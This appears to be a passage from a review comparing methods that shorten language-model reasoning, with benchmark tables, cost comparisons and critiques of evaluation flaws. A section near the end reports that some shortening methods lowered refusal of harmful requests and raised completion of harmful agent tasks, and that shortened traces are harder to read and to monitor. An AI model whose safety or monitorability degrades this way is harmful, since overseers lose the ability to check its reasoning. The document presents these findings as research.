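| O1-Pruner | 79.2%, 206 | 59.2%, 455 | 78.7%, 118 | 51.9%, 417 |
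| Soft Thinking | 90.7%, 287 | 75.4%, 613 | 80.0%, 274 | 55.2%, 476 |
| TokenSkip | 88.6%, 215 | 40.8%, 314 | 79.3%, 210 | 51.6%, 365 |

Chain of Draft saves the most tokens and loses the most accuracy in mathematics. On MATH-500, the three Qwen models lost 60, 32 and 26 points, with smaller losses for larger models. On CommonsenseQA, the method cut the Qwen models' output by at least 95%, and their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +2.5 points. But the benchmark requires a last line such as "Final Answer: B", which takes up most of the 7-billion-parameter model's eight-token response. That model was therefore answering with almost no reasoning, so the result is more evidence of how little reasoning the questions need than of how well five-word drafts work. The Llama models lost accuracy on the same questions, from 3 points for the largest to 14 for the smallest.

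O1-Pruner used 8% to 30% fewer tokens on mathematics problems with the two Qwen models it could be used to train, but accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points. On GSM8K with the 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 86.6% using 234 tokens, while Sketch-of-Thought, which needs no training of the model itself, scored 89.5% using 89 tokens. O1-Pruner was designed for models that reason at length, and these Qwen models average under 600 tokens. When Gao and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with O1-Pruner's reward, it used fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

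Soft Thinking, the continuous-vector method, shortens outputs little, if at all. On the Qwen models, its outputs ranged from 6% longer than full reasoning to 12% shorter. Skeleton-of-Thought writes an outline and then expands each point. The expansions can run in parallel, so its token count may understate the time it saves.

Adding worked examples to the prompt changed how the methods ranked. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Skeleton-of-Thought improved as they added more examples, and with four or more it overtook full reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Chain of Draft and Sketch-of-Thought barely improved on GSM8K. Planted errors in the examples, such as missing steps or altered numbers, also hurt these two methods most.

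### Why TokenSkip helped Llama and hurt Qwen

TokenSkip's results on MATH-500 differ sharply between the two model families.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.0% to 40.8% | 579 to 314 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 77.0% to 42.2% | 558 to 319 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 81.4% to 44.4% | 545 to 314 |
| Llama, 1B | 13.0% to 27.6% | 701 to 405 |
| Llama, 8B | 33.2% to 46.0% | 740 to 355 |
| Llama, 70B | 75.2% to 66.6% | 583 to 372 |

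Huang and colleagues suggest that TokenSkip's choice of tokens fits Llama's internal representations but conflicts with Qwen's. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how TokenSkip works, because LLMLingua-2 scores the tokens without using either model's internal representations. TokenSkip also never lowered a Qwen model's score by more than two points on the other three datasets.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama's gain on MATH-500 comes from a low starting point. Huang and colleagues measured 33.2% with 740 tokens for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Xia and colleagues measured 48.6% with 503. After TokenSkip, the two tests almost agree. Xia and colleagues got 46.7% with 349 tokens at γ = 0.7, and Huang and colleagues got 46.0% with 355. Against Xia and colleagues' baseline, Huang and colleagues' result would be a loss of 2.6 points instead of a gain of 12.8. The TokenSkip results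 on GSM8K are just as close, at 82.5% and 81.9%, both with 150 tokens.

This agreement suggests that Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and γ = 0.7, but they do not report the Llama version, the value of γ or the token cap in their paper or its appendix. They describe the prompt only as a fixed instruction followed by the question, with rules for formatting the answer.

Many of the baseline answers may have been unfinished or in a format that the grading program couldn't read. A different Llama version can't explain the low baseline on its own. Soft Thinking used the same weights without training and scored 48.0%, so the model could evidently solve far more than a third of the problems. Better reasoning is an unlikely source of that 15-point gain, because Soft Thinking never added more than about three points on MATH-500 with the Qwen models. The smallest Llama model's score of 14.3% on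 LogiQA also suggests a format problem, since guessing among the four options would give 25%. Fine-tuning would teach a model to finish in the expected way. The published figures don't separate unreadable answers from unfinished ones.

The Qwen baseline looks normal. Fan and colleagues measured 71.2% accuracy with 575 tokens for the same 7-billion-parameter model, and 50.4% with 326 tokens when they used TokenSkip. Extending their curve slightly, to 314 tokens, gives about 48%. Heavy shortening could therefore explain most of the 34-point fall, leaving about 8 points unexplained. The same calculation leaves about 15 points unexplained for the 14-billion-parameter model. When Fan and colleagues set TokenSkip's target ratio as low as 0.2, its accuracy dropped sharply at every model size they tested.

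The three Qwen models also differed by no more than 4 points and 5 tokens, despite their different sizes. Training all three on the same reference solutions could produce this pattern. TokenSkip is supposed to use each model's own traces, but Huang and colleagues don't say whose traces they used. A tight token cap is a less likely cause, since the Llama models' outputs were longer on average and the cap should have affected them more. Rerunning the Qwen models on their own traces at several values of γ would test these explanations.

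Other papers document this baseline better. *CRISP* (2026), which tests its own pruning method against TokenSkip, reports using γ = 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for TokenSkip. It also randomly cut TokenSkip's training set to the size of its own, but TokenSkip may need more examples than CRISP's method does. Also, a single γ gives only one point on TokenSkip's curve.

### Reward-trained methods under the same caps

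In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared length rewards on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, including their own method, Laser, which adds a bonus to correct answers below a target length. Laser-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and updates them during training. Laser-DE also reduces the penalty on long wrong answers, as did Wu and colleagues' version of Laser-D.

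Laser-D finds its targets by sampling eight answers to each of about 500 questions. For each difficulty level, it picks the shortest length l at which

P(l) · C ≥ 1

where P(l) is the share of answers that fit within l tokens and C is the minimum number of right answers that defines the level: 6 for easy questions, 3 for medium and 1 for hard. One sixth of the answers must fit for easy questions, one third for medium ones, and all of them for hard ones. The target for hard questions therefore stays near the 16,384-token maximum, so Laser-D puts almost no pressure on them.

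The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. L1-Max is the version of L1 that penalises only answers over the requested length.

| Training and setting | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Token cap, 2,048 | 45.5% | 943 |
| L1-Max, 1,024 | 47.5% | 959 |
| L1-Max, 4,096 | 51.4% | 1,245 |
| Token cap, 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 |
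| Laser-DE, 1,024 | 58.0% | 2,763 |
| Token cap, 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 54.7% | 3,085 |
| Laser-D, 4,096 | 60.3% | 3,520 |

L1-Max does best at the shortest lengths. Interpolating between the two tightest caps gives about 47% at 1,245 tokens, which is about 4 points below L1-Max. The Laser methods do best from about 2,800 tokens up.

Liu and colleagues then stopped every model's thinking at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and had it answer from what it had written. L1-Max was the most accurate at the tightest limits, where Arora and Zanette's reward also did well. Its accuracy levelled off at higher limits, probably because L1-Max's outputs averaged only about 1,000 tokens, so a larger budget made little difference. Laser-D and Laser-DE gave the best results at moderate limits and on harder questions.

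ThinkPrune roughly matched basic Laser when the token limit was loose, but it did poorly on hard problems even with plenty of tokens available. This may be because ThinkPrune's training caps start at about 4,000 tokens, so training gives few rewards for long solutions to hard problems. Before training, over 75% of responses to AIME problems ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH-500. Liu and colleagues tested the published ThinkPrune models without retraining them, so other differences in training could also have contributed.

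Laser's developers tried nine settings across its three versions, four for Arora and Zanette's reward, and only two for L1-Max, so their own method had more chances to do well. They also trained each setting only once. With Arora and Zanette's reward, outputs lengthened from 2,629 to 3,402 tokens as the penalty weight α fell from 0.4 to 0.1, but shrank to 2,798 at 0.05. A weaker penalty shouldn't shorten outputs, so differences of several hundred tokens may come from chance in training.

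The result for Arora and Zanette's reward at tight limits is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found for Kimi k1.5's reward. Both rewards compare answers within a group.

Whether a token cap or Arora and Zanette's reward scores higher depends on the questions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 8,192-token cap scored 81.8% on MATH-500 and 24.8% on AIME 2024, while the reward at α = 0.2 scored 78.1% and 28.1%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. On a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the cap scored higher on both benchmarks but used 58% more tokens on average.

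### Six methods on a very small model

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, from September 2026, also tests its own method, TokenProbe, alongside six others on Qwen3-0.6B, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer. PEAR and ETR are reinforcement-learning methods that use entropy. PEAR penalises high entropy while the model thinks and penalises it less once the model starts answering. ETR gives a bonus when entropy falls steadily over a correct trace.

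| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40.7% | 5,890 | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| NoThink | 10.3% | 1,156 | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| DEER | 16.0% | 1,891 | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| PEAR | 41.8% | 4,240 | 69.6% | 43.4% |
| ETR | 42.2% | 4,566 | 70.4% | 39.8% |
| L1 | 43.2% | 4,573 | 71.4% | 42.2% |
| O1-Pruner | 39.5% | 5,248 | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| TokenProbe, KL version | 42.3% | 2,023 | 72.0% | 44.6% |
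| TokenProbe, RS version | 36.3% | 1,806 | 68.6% | 36.1% |

TokenProbe treats a passage as essential when the model assigned its tokens higher probability than the rest of the response. Its KL version puts extra pressure on tokens outside these passages once a trace exceeds its length budget. Its RS version changes the reward signal for each token, but only in correct answers. Selective Context, by contrast, deletes the most predictable tokens.

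L1 has the highest average accuracy, but the leading scores are too close to rank. AIME's 30 problems make up a quarter of the average, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.8 points. The KL version of TokenProbe stands out only for its short outputs.

The averages for DEER and NoThink are not reliable. Both score exactly 0.0% on AMC's 83 problems and on OlympiadBench's 675, yet DEER solves 13.3% of the AIME problems, which are usually harder than AMC's. A fault in extracting or grading the answers is more plausible than failure on every problem. DEER also ran at a confidence threshold of 0.9, where Yang and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall sharply, so its 19-point loss on MATH-500 shows only how it performs at one poor setting.

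L1's outputs were also surprisingly long, averaging 4,573 tokens, although the lengths requested in training ranged from 100 to 2,048. In the test by Liu and colleagues, L1-Max averaged at most 1,245. The 0.6-billion-parameter model may not have learned to follow length requests in one pass through the training data, or the test prompts may not have contained them.

The 8,192-token limit lowers the baselines too. Qwen3-8B scored 33.3% on AIME 2025 in this test, while Gao and colleagues measured 67.2% with up to 32,000 tokens. The RS version of TokenProbe raised this model's average accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3%, but some of that gain may come from finishing within the limit.

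The paper tested the unmodified Qwen3-4B with a cutoff at 2,048 tokens to check whether training did more than cut the output short. The model's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, while the two TokenProbe versions scored 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same length. The gap of about 30 points overstates the benefit of training, because the unmodified model had no chance to answer from its partial trace.

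Which version of TokenProbe works better depends on the model's size. The KL version led by 6.0 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the RS version led by 5.6 on the 8-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that RS adds its extra signal only to correct answers, and about 38% of the smallest model's attempts during training were correct, compared with 59% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

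### Comparing whole models

Running several methods on the same model helps isolate the effect of each. Comparing different models can help a customer decide which to buy, but it can't show which shortening method works best, because the models also differ in size, training data, reasoning style and price.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-8B with shortened reasoning scored 62.7% using 1,476 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4% using 1,586. But the researchers prompted Gemini to think for at most 2,048 tokens and let the Qwen model write up to 8,192. When they raised Gemini's limit to about 8,000, it scored 88.0% using 2,581 tokens, far above any of the small models.

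The small models are much cheaper to run. At $12 per million output tokens, Gemini's 2,581 tokens cost 3.1 cents per question. The paper estimates $0.10 per million for Qwen3-4B, so the 2,026 tokens from its RS version cost about 0.02 cents. Gemini answers about 26 more questions correctly out of 100, so each extra right answer costs roughly 12 cents. Gemini is the better choice for users who would lose more than that from a wrong answer, at least on questions like these.

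*OckBench* compares 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 100 mathematics, 60 programming and 40 science questions. It chose the questions from a larger pool, keeping those on which models' output lengths varied most. This makes differences between models easier to see, but also larger than they would be on ordinary questions. The costs below are for output tokens over all 200 questions, at May 2026 prices.

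| Model and setting | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, max | 80.0% | 72,626 | $12.60 |
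| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.5% | 26,178 | $12.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.0% | 55,329 | $35.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | $3.50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave much longer answers than GPT-5.4, but its run cost half as much because each token was about 53 times cheaper. The longer answers would still take more time to generate at the same speed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens were also cheap, but not cheap enough to offset the length of its answers.

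According to *OckBench*, small models can cost more than large ones because they overthink. Its main example, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote 4.4 times as much as the 397-billion-parameter model, but its run was still cheaper, and each right answer cost about the same, 8 cents compared with 9. Qwen3.6-27B is a better example, since it cost almost three times as much as the larger model and was less accurate.

The benchmark ranks models by a combined score, OckScore:

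accuracy − λ·ln(1 + T/10,000)

where T is the mean number of tokens and λ is 10. GPT-5.5 ranks first at "medium", with 82.2, ahead of the more accurate "xhigh" with 81.6. If λ were below about 8.7, "xhigh" would beat "medium".

A higher effort setting doesn't always produce longer answers. GPT-5.4's mathematics answers averaged 4,646 tokens at "low", 3,235 at "medium" and 659 at "high". The last figure may be misleading, because *OckBench* counts failed requests as wrong answers but leaves them out of the mean length.

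*OckBench* also tested two shortening methods. Mixing the weights of Qwen3-4B-Thinking and its non-thinking counterpart in a 60/40 ratio cut tokens by 56% and lowered accuracy from 22.0% to 20.0%. DIET, a length penalty that adjusts to difficulty, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 43% and raised accuracy from 14.5% to 15.5%. Both savings are substantial, but much smaller than the 26-fold difference in token use between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

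### Which rankings carry over

Chain of Draft had the most consistent results, with short outputs and reduced accuracy. It had the shortest outputs in 21 of *EffiReason-Bench*'s 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it lowered accuracy in all 12 mathematics tests. *HRBench* (2026) re-implemented 12 published methods on models that can answer with or without a thinking phase. Among the prompting methods, Chain of Draft was again one of those that used the fewest tokens, saving about 80%, and it had the lowest accuracy, 34.0%. On CommonsenseQA, it saved tokens with almost no loss of accuracy only for Qwen.

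Soft Thinking never scored more than 1.6 points below full reasoning in any of the 24 combinations, so it is a safe choice for accuracy, but it saves few tokens. TokenSkip saved between 19% and 52% of the tokens. Outside MATH-500, it never lowered accuracy by more than two points. On MATH-500, it ranked anywhere from near the top for the smaller Llama models to last for the largest Qwen model.

The rankings of O1-Pruner, L1 and DEER vary from test to test. O1-Pruner did well on one small reasoning model and poorly on Qwen models without long reasoning. L1 gave some of the shortest outputs in one test and long ones in another. DEER beat rules based on repeated answers in Mo and colleagues' tests. It came near the bottom on Qwen3-0.6B, but that test used a poor threshold and its grading was suspect.

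Routing methods gave steadier results in *HRBench*, saving 18% to 21% of tokens and scoring between 43% and 45%. The methods that *HRBench* labels speculative mostly lengthened the output, by 11% to 30%. The best method varied by benchmark. RASC, a prompting method, scored highest on AIME with 83.3%, but it used about five times as many tokens as the baseline. Budget-Guidance scored highest on MATH-500 with 87.8%, and a third method led on GPQA.

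## Effects of shorter reasoning that accuracy does not show

Comparisons of methods for shortening reasoning mostly measure whether the model still answers mathematics questions correctly. A model can do well on these tests and still become easier to misuse or harder to check.

### Safety, unanswerable questions and other languages

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their unshortened originals on four benchmarks:

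- HarmBench has 400 requests for harmful content. The score is the share of responses that a classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels safe.
- AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that take several steps and the use of tools. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is better.
- FaithEval asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. The score is the share on which the model admits this.
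- MMLU-ProX has exam questions in 29 languages and measures accuracy.

Both models in each comparison received the same prompts and always chose the most likely next token. The study includes methods covered earlier and three others. Thinkless trains a model to decide when to think, VeriThinker trains a model to verify solutions, and merging combines the weights of several models. Zeng and colleagues also trained their own models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of responses in which the better one was also shorter.

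The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. The last column is the change in mean length on HarmBench.

| Original model | Method | HarmBench | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Exact | −10.0 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −19% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Max | −10.8 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −26% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise" | −5.8 | −2.4 | +3.1 | +29% |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | −3.5 | −0.8 | −5.6 | −27% |
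| Qwen3-8B | DPO | −3.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1-Exact | −1.2 | −16.4 | −0.5 | −2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1-Max | −0.7 | −14.4 | +2.0 | +3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | "Be concise" | 0.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 | +77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | −3.0 | −16.8 | −0.8 | +39% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1-Exact | −1.5 | −3.8 | +4.2 | −14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1-Max | −1.7 | −1.8 | +3.5 | −16% |
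| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "Be concise" | +0.5 | +0.2 | −4.9 | +40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | VeriThinker | −1.0 | +2.6 | −10.2 | −14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DPO | +4.3 | +3.2 | +1.8 | −23% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging, five versions | −9.5 to +3.7 | −1.2 to +6.6 | −5.6 to +25.6 | −68% to −84% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DPO | +10.7 | +6.8 | +4.3 | −73% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | −10.0 | +5.6 | +7.7 | −51% |

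On Qwen3-8B, L1 made the model less safe and slightly better at the other two tasks. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the safety loss is about 3.4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the loss. AgentHarm completion also rose, from 55.5% to between 61% and 62%, but that benchmark is small enough that chance could explain the rise. TokenSkip mainly hurt multilingual accuracy, and its loss on HarmBench is about one standard error. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, L1 left safety almost unchanged, but the model responded much less often that a question had no answer.

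The amount of shortening doesn't explain the safety losses. TokenSkip shortened Qwen3-8B's HarmBench traces more than L1-Exact did, but reduced safety about a third as much. Instructing the model to be concise made these traces longer, yet safety still fell. Thinkless produced longer traces on all three benchmarks, so its safety losses aren't evidence about the effects of shorter reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two mechanisms: training for brevity may overwrite earlier safety training, or a short trace may leave less room for reasoning about harm. Their study lacks the control needed to choose between them, a model fine-tuned on the same data with no pressure to be brief. Earlier work they cite found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. The results are a good reason to retest a model for safety after shortening its reasoning, but they don't show that shorter reasoning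 caused the losses. Zeng and colleagues give no target ratio for TokenSkip and describe it as training-free, although it requires fine-tuning.

Their safety labels seem fairly reliable, since human annotators agreed with Llama Guard on 463 of 513 sampled responses. Their combined score is less helpful. For each benchmark it is

E = (A / A₀)² · √(L₀ / L)

where A is the benchmark score, L is the mean length, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. O1-Pruner lowered QwQ's share of safe responses from 64.2% to 54.2% and its length from 1,718 tokens to 847. That gives E = 1.02, a slight improvement. Zeng and colleagues calculate E separately for each benchmark so that gains elsewhere can't hide a safety loss, but here the token savings hide it.

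The DPO models are meant to show that shortening a model's reasoning need not make it less trustworthy. On Qwen3-8B, DPO cut reasoning by 19.3% on GSM8K and MATH-500 without losing accuracy. But the original model scored only 63.0% on MATH-500, barely above its 60.0% on the much harder AIME 2025, so many of its MATH-500 answers may have been unfinished or misgraded. On two sets of AIME problems, DPO made the traces 4.5% and 6.7% longer. The result for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looks stronger, because its traces became much shorter and its safety improved greatly. But part of that shortening may come from the extra refusals, if the model needs less reasoning to refuse a request than to fulfil it.

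### Losses that an average hides

Mean accuracy on an ordinary benchmark can also hide larger losses on its hardest problems. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations at paragraph breaks, which made it more likely to continue the solution than to question it. On MATH-500, this saved 31.3% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. From the easiest of the five difficulty levels to the hardest, accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. On 128 competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 7.0 points and saved only 14.1% of the tokens.

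An average can even rise while accuracy on hard questions falls. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a version of its penalty that cut a small model's tokens by 71% and raised its mean accuracy over six benchmarks from 42.3% to 42.7%. Accuracy rose on four benchmarks but fell from 26.7% to 25.2% on AIME24 and from 23.3% to 20.6% on AIME25. Each loss is less than one problem out of 30, so this is much weaker evidence of a real decline than Vitenko's.

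According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length matters most on questions that a model solves only some of the time, and makes little difference on those it nearly always or almost never gets right. A benchmark made up mostly of those last two kinds will therefore show little loss of accuracy, even if shorter reasoning makes the model much worse on the questions it sometimes solves.

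Training for shorter reasoning can also lower accuracy in subjects outside the training data. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty on science questions from GPQA. After 200 steps, accuracy had fallen from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. They call the overall effect on performance slight, but the 19-point loss on AIME is large. The loss in science may also be understated, because GPQA-Diamond is normally a subset of the GPQA questions they trained on.

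Other models improved in subjects they hadn't trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a model that lost 3 points on AIME but gained 3.7 points in programming, with outputs 31.8% shorter. Bian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 16.0% to 25.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the original answers were probably unfinished or unreadable, and the score may have risen because more answers were usable. *Hint Tuning* (2026) maintained accuracy in programming and science but saved no tokens there.

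Shorter reasoning can also reduce the number of questions a model solves at least once over repeated attempts, even if its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose one model solves each of ten questions half the time, while another always solves five and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but with ten attempts per question the first model will almost certainly solve all ten at least once, and the second will still solve only five. This difference matters to users who generate many answers and can check which are right, for example by running tests on code.

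*RoRecomp* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for shortening reasoning, kept or improved accuracy on single attempts, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 1.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *DeepCompress* (2025) similarly found that a model's shorter responses did better on single attempts, but that its longer ones caught up and usually overtook them over many attempts. The length reward may not have caused RoRecomp's loss. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

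### Less checking, and sometimes less exploring

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines what length rewards remove from reasoning traces. It adapts a scheme that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving problems aloud. GPT-5 assigned each sentence of a trace to one of eight activities, agreeing with human annotators on 86% of a test set. The table gives the average number of tokens that small models used for four of these activities across 100 olympiad-level problems, with each activity's share of the total in brackets.

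| Activity | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the problem | 2,666 (27%) | 447 (18%) | 841 (21%) | 1,505 (28%) |
| Exploring tentative ideas | 1,309 (13%) | 369 (15%) | 436 (11%) | 465 (9%) |
| Carrying out a plan | 3,404 (34%) | 829 (34%) | 1,597 (39%) | 1,960 (37%) |
| Checking | 1,131 (11%) | 170 (7%) | 339 (8%) | 528 (10%) |
| All eight activities | 9,897 | 2,437 | 4,054 | 5,312 |

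All three methods cut checking by a larger percentage than the trace as a whole, and L1 cut it by 85%. L1 cut exploring slightly less than everything else, so exploring made up a larger share of the trace. Arora and Zanette's reward cut exploring the most, by 64%, and left analysis at about its original share.

Li and colleagues conclude that Arora and Zanette's reward best preserves the structure of the original reasoning. But that reward shortened the traces least, which may be why more of the structure survived. Length may also explain their finding that L1 removed the most loops between analysis and checking, since a trace a quarter as long has less room for loops. In addition, L1 started from DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of the baseline model, and that extra training may account for some of the difference.

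Some of a model's checking may be unnecessary. In 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found that the model could already give the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. In 97% of those cases, the check left the answer unchanged. Removing only the unnecessary checks is difficult. A small classifier could partly predict which checks would correct a wrong answer, but two attempts at selective steering did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and length.

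Counts of words such as "Wait" can overstate how much less a model checks its reasoning. When Vitenko blocked the words that usually introduce doubt, in one trace the model kept checking in Chinese.

### Whether a short trace can still be read

Xia and colleagues had a model restore a shortened TokenSkip trace to full sentences, and they could compare the result with the original. On a new question, the fine-tuned model writes the short trace directly, so there is no original to recover and the restoring model has to invent the sentences it adds.

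An exact match between a restored trace and the original would not show that either reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that late steps in a trace often had little or no causal influence on the prediction, and sometimes a negative one. On GSM8K, this began at about the fifth of six steps. A restored trace could explain such steps fluently even though the answer didn't depend on them.

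Restoring a shortened trace can also hide mistakes. If the short trace contained "26 - 5 22", a capable model might change the 22 to the correct 21 while restoring it, and a reader of the restored trace would not see the error. A better test would change a number in the short trace, have the original model continue from there, and check whether its answer changes accordingly.

Anwar and colleagues measured how training with a length penalty affects the readability of reasoning traces. GPT-5.6-Luna rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility to a person, and the two ratings were combined into a geometric mean. Over 200 training steps, the median length on GPQA questions fell from 681 tokens to 230, and the combined rating on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The rating fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME, but only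 from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro. In its shortened trace for one multiple-choice question about neural networks, the model picked the right option and wrote only that many of the others were false. After further training to make the traces more informative, it went through the alternatives one by one.

That further training rewards traces that make the model's own output more predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the token savings. Longer traces aren't necessarily more informative. When Anwar and colleagues removed a constraint from the training, the traces grew from 515 tokens to 1,931, but their rating fell from 3.47 to 3.25.

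Vitenko found little loss of readability. GPT-5.6-Luna accepted 83.5% of the steered traces as worked examples for a student, compared with 85.0% of the originals, without knowing which method had produced each solution. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points. On the hardest problems acceptance fell from 75.0% to 67.5%, but that is a difference of only three traces out of 40. These results are compatible with the losses under the length penalty, because the test included only correct solutions, and a neat solution can teach well even if it omits alternatives the model considered.

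*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that long traces make oversight harder for weaker models and tire human readers, so it counts shortness as one part of legibility. The other part is how well a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. A shorter trace scores higher on length by definition, so only the continuation test can show whether it is easier to follow. Both experiments that compared traces before and after shortening used a language model as the judge, so they don't show how well people can follow the traces.

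### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Shortening can also remove errors by preventing harmful overthinking, in which a model abandons a right answer. In text-only tests by Caldarella and colleagues, a Qwen3 model scored 55.8% on GPQA with full reasoning, but would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped each trace at the first point where it could give the right answer. On AIME 2025, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%.

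A real stopping rule could not achieve these gains, just as it could not match OTBench's best possible curves. Luck probably inflates the gains too, because each GPQA question has four options, and a model that switches answers several times may land on the right one without having solved the problem.

Many of the reversals are still real mistakes. Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify 4,842 cases from models that reason about images. Most were logical errors or misreadings of the image, and few were calculation errors. In one case, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

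Early stopping can make such reversals more common. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models after five unchanged answers in a row, the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model may switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back, and stopping it in between keeps the wrong answer.

Vitenko compared stopping with continuing from the same partial reasoning traces. On 387 questions, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned until four trial answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue, so continuing corrected more answers than it spoiled on these questions. Ending the thinking phase there and having the model write out its answer was 3.9 points less accurate than continuing. Steering the model as it continued cut the remaining thinking by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −3.2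 to +2.7.

In one of Vitenko's tests, asking Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition cut token use by 32% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points from a baseline of 63.3%. The test used 322 GSM8K questions that the model had not solved consistently. The confidence interval for the gain, 0.1 to 5.4 points, barely excludes zero. Steering cut token use by 51% on the same questions, with no clear change in accuracy.
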